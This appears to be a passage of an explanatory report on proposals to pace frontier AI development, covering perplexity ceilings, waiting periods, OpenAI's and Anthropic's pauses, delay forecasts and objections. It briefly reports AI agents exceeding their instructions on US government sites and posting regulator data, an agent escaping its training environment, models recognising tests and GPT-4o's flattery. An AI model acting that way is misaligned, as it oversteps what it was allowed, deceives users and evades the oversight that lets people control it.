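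| Pachocki's ceiling | Development beyond an agreed score | A milestone in monitoring, such as a successor to reading models' written reasoning | Developers, by mutual commitment |
| Altman and Brockman's limits | How far AI surpasses people | Evidence of adequate safeguards at each threshold | Not specified |
| AI Futures Project's pause | AI research and development | A deal with China for a managed slowdown, or the failure of talks | Governments, through an international deal |

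Enforcement is the weakest part of most of these plans. Altman and Brockman want shared rules so that cautious companies do not fall behind. But, as Constantin points out, they do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that crossed it. A voluntary ceiling does not constrain a company until its next model is about to cross it, which is when the company has the strongest reason to withdraw. Several developers have already loosened their safety promises because of competition.

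A waiting period is easier to define, but it would be hard for outsiders to check because companies use their models for research in private. The embedded evaluators in Amodei's plan could help. A company might also avoid the rule by making many improvements that are each too small to start a new wait, although gradual progress is usually better for safety.

### Perplexity as a shared measure

Pachocki wants to base the ceiling partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts each next piece of a text. Lower scores are better. Companies split text into pieces of different sizes, and smaller pieces are usually easier to predict, so raw scores from different companies' models are not comparable.

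Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most of what people call AI methods only harness an ability that comes from learning to predict a very large body of text. If so, a prediction score should track general ability better than a test of any one skill. OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, which is

−(1/N) × Σ log p

where N is the number of pieces, called tokens, and p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, a score of 0.69 means that the model is on average about as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens.

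*OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, while OpenAI's latest models score below 0.8. Pachocki, the chief scientist, expects "further transformative capabilities" at scores between 0.68 and 0.70, though he does not know what they will be. He also expects models to get better at recognising tests, and the main methods of checking their alignment to become less reliable. He thinks AI could help bring about fundamental advances in training as soon as 2027, according to *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (Reuters, 2026).

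Scores are hard to compare across companies, but this problem is probably solvable. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its scores. Suppose two models predict the same page equally well, each with a total −log p of 700. If one company splits the page into 1,000 tokens, its model scores 0.70 per token. If the other splits it into 1,250, its model scores 0.56 and appears far more advanced. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove this difference, and OpenAI staff replied that such an adjustment was not hard.

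A harder problem to fix is that perplexity measures only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from text. Developers then improve the model through further training and by giving it more time to reason. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. A limit set just below GPT-4's score would therefore have allowed most of the company's progress between 2023 and late 2025.

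*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress would continue under such a ceiling. Ivanov fitted a line to 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, predicting each model's score on a general index of AI capabilities from its perplexity and release date. At the same perplexity, scores rose 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open models overall. On these figures, a ceiling would cut the speed of progress roughly in half at most, with a plausible range for the remaining speed of 35 to 75 percent of the original. Ivanov says the result may not hold for closed models, especially if a ceiling pushed companies to put all their effort into the later stages.

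Companies might also cheat. Ivanov notes that a model that never predicted the letter Z would have infinitely bad perplexity but could still be extremely capable. Subtler tricks might be harder to spot. Still, a flawed shared measure would be better than none. Ajeya Cotra, who investigated the Hugging Face attack for METR, considers perplexity a natural measure for setting limits. It would work better as one of several measures than as the whole rule, which is how Pachocki proposed it.

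### What OpenAI and Anthropic have done

OpenAI has paused frontier training twice. The first pause followed the attack on Hugging Face, and Heath reported that the company also moved resources into safety. The second came in September, after an agent escaped its training environment. OpenAI had also just disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching US government websites. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that in one case the agents found public information from the financial regulator and posted it elsewhere on the internet.

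OpenAI promised to resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, and expected to pause again as other problems emerged. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that training restarted on 1 October after an 11-day pause, but Condon's account dates the decision to stop to 25 September, which would make the pause about six days. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that the company had tightened its security and blocked internet access during frontier training.

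These pauses show that a leading developer can stop its most important work at short notice and survive. Altman and Brockman say the September pause had "a real competitive cost". But OpenAI was reacting to failures that had already happened, and it decided for itself when its safeguards were good enough. Blocking internet access is a sensible precaution, but the company could have taken it before an agent escaped.

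Without waiting for an incident, Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. Amodei announced the delay on 30 November and was prepared to extend it. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) also reports that Anthropic will try a shorter version of the waiting period. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research on making future models more capable.

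### Why six weeks may gain only two or three days

Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week training delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 6 percent of the delay.

The estimate comes from the AI Futures Project's computer model of how AI speeds up its own development. In that model, computing power and research effort produce better AI, which then does more of the research. Forecasters can run the model with and without a delay and compare when a capability arrives. Because they are unsure about many of the inputs, they repeat the comparison under a wide range of assumptions and report the middle result.

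The delay shrinks so much because Anthropic did not stop its other research. Its staff can keep improving their methods with existing models, so the new training run will start later but from a better position. The delay also happens only once, whereas a waiting period applies to each new model, and every model that researchers receive late delays the models after it.

| Waiting period | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
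|---|---|---|
| 14 days, throughout the period of rapid self-improvement | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days, for every improved model from January 2027 | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These forecasts depend on how much automated research will speed up progress, which nobody has yet fully observed. Lifland thinks two to three days is slightly too low and calls the figures for the longer waiting period highly uncertain. The exact numbers are less certain than the general conclusion that delaying one training run does little if everything around it continues.

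Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This is consistent with Lifland's estimate, since Amodei is describing how much of its lead Anthropic would lose and Lifland is estimating how much later the dangers would arrive. A company can give up a good part of its lead and still gain almost no time for the rest of the world, which is a strong argument for rules that apply to every company.

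Anthropic mainly wanted to use those six weeks for security and alignment work. If that work makes the next model much harder to steal, the delay will have been worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrive on the same day as they would have without it. To judge this, outsiders would need to know what the company fixed.

### The objection that it is far too little

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h. He thinks the driver should stop, but he interpreted Dario Amodei's first essay as a proposal to slow to 50 km/h. After Amodei's second essay, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) changed that figure to 85 km/h.

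To support this, he calculates that if six more generations of Claude separate us from an AI that nobody can stop, six 14-day waits would give humanity 84 more days. He acknowledges that this estimate is generous, because it assumes no progress happens during the waits. Lifland's model, which allows for other research to continue, gives two to four weeks.

Häggström also objects that Amodei would accept the longer wait of 60 to 90 days only if competitors had to do the same. He thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever its rivals do. The reply is that if one careful company stops, less careful ones may reach the same point a little later. But this doesn't justify a company doing almost nothing on its own. Lifland's figures suggest that Anthropic could adopt a longer wait and gain weeks rather than days, though it would lose some research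 and has not made public how much.

Lifland thinks even Amodei's full plan would leave too much risk. Amodei believes the right choices can make the risk very small, but Lifland believes this would take many years of slowdown, since researchers are not close to knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so Lifland considers an international agreement necessary. If China refused, Lifland thinks America should resume development, but as slowly as it could without losing its lead.

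Another disagreement is about what to limit. Lifland prefers to cap the computing power that companies use for AI research, because judging whether a model is safe requires a science that does not yet exist. In a reply to Davidmanheim, Zach Stein-Perlman adds that if companies stop only the training of stronger models, their researchers will keep finding better methods. Capabilities could then jump when the limit ends or someone steals those methods. A cap on research computing would prevent some of this build-up, but it might also restrict safety research unless the rule exempted it.

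### The objection from lost benefits

Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, a slowdown would lead to deaths that AI could have prevented.

A rough calculation shows how much a slowdown would have to reduce the risk of human extinction to save lives overall. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would eventually prevent a tenth of these deaths, and a slowdown delayed this by a year, 6 million more people would die. The world has about 8.2 billion people, so the delay would prevent more deaths than it caused, on average, if it reduced that risk by more than about 0.07 percentage points, or one in 1,400.

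That threshold will seem low to someone who takes the risk of extinction seriously but not to someone who thinks the risk is negligible, and no measurement can settle their disagreement. A year's delay in which nobody learned anything useful would still lead to the same 6 million deaths and save no one, so what developers do with the time still matters more than the length of the delay.

Slowing capability gains need not take away the systems people already have. Hospitals and laboratories have not yet made full use of current models, and much of the benefit will depend on how quickly they reorganise their work. But some benefits would still be lost, because the strongest models have produced the most striking scientific results.

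### The objection from China

After meeting Chinese President Xi Jinping in September, President Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was far ahead of China and meant to stay ahead. Amodei shares some of this concern about keeping the lead over China, and it is one of his reasons for rejecting a pause.

His answer is to slow China as well by denying it advanced chips. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, and thinks the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Better security also helps, because the lead is of little use if Chinese agents can copy the model weights. This is a good reason to treat Anthropic's six weeks of security work as part of the answer to China rather than a concession to it.

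A lead allows a short slowdown, but probably not the extra year or two Amodei hopes for. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and open models were already less than a year behind closed ones in late 2025. A longer slowdown would need either much tighter chip controls or China's cooperation. Trump and Xi have made a start by agreeing to share information on AI dangers, and Amodei refers to a new hotline for reporting incidents. But checking that neither side is secretly training a stronger model is much harder than exchanging warnings, and Amodei accepts that verifying compliance will be difficult.

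### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). He meant that Anthropic wants rules that would protect it from competition.

The charge has some merit. A company worth more than a trillion dollars can afford audits and evaluators more easily than a new competitor can, and a rule that slows every company tends to keep the leaders ahead. Amodei published the plan less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading, when investors had good reason to care about its competitive position.

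However, several of his requests are odd for a company seeking protection. He wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas. He also opposes weakening the law that makes companies pay for harm they cause through carelessness, and he would let the government block Anthropic's own models. The waiting period would apply to companies that train the most capable models, so Anthropic would be among the first to be delayed.

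Amodei's motives do not determine whether the rules are good. Legislators can reduce the danger of regulatory capture by exempting developers far behind the frontier and by giving the decisions to an agency that companies do not control. Mowshowitz, who has often criticised Anthropic, supports Amodei on state law and liability. He is more critical of the company's strategy of leading the field to raise its standards, because this also encourages others to race.

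### What pacing takes from each case

In their proposals, Altman and Brockman accept much of the case for caution. They put the burden of proof on developers, who would have to show that their safeguards are adequate before crossing each threshold. They would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) reports their warning that even a perfectly aligned AI "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". If so, fixing every fault that developers find would still not justify unlimited progress.

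OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" and does not adopt the stricter conclusion that companies should stop. It also keeps the step-by-step method of iterative deployment. Pacing is meant to give developers enough time between steps, which is the condition iterative deployment has had the most trouble meeting.

Amodei's waiting period may combine the two cases better than a ceiling does. It would stop a company from using a new model to build a stronger one, but would not by itself stop the company from releasing the new model. Customers could therefore find faults in the model before it helped build its successor. Sixty days would have been plenty of time to notice GPT-4o's flattery, and just enough for OpenAI to work out what its agents were doing, which took about seven weeks. It would be far too short to discover how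 a model affects a child's schooling.
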